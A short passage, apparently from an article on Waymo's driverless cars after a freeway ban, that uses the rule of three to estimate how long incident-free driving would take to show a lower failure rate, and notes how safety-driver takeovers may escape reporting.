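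The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much data that might take. In the weeks before the ban, Waymo's cars had a known incident about every three and a half days. If the cars drove as much as before, about 11 days without an incident would suggest that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 110 days without an incident, and probably longer, because three of the earlier incidents happened on the same day and so may not have been independent.

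Waymo can't collect that evidence with driverless cars while those cars stay off the freeways. It could test the fix with safety drivers, but if a driver took over because the car was heading for the cones, it isn't clear that Waymo would have to report a system failure.
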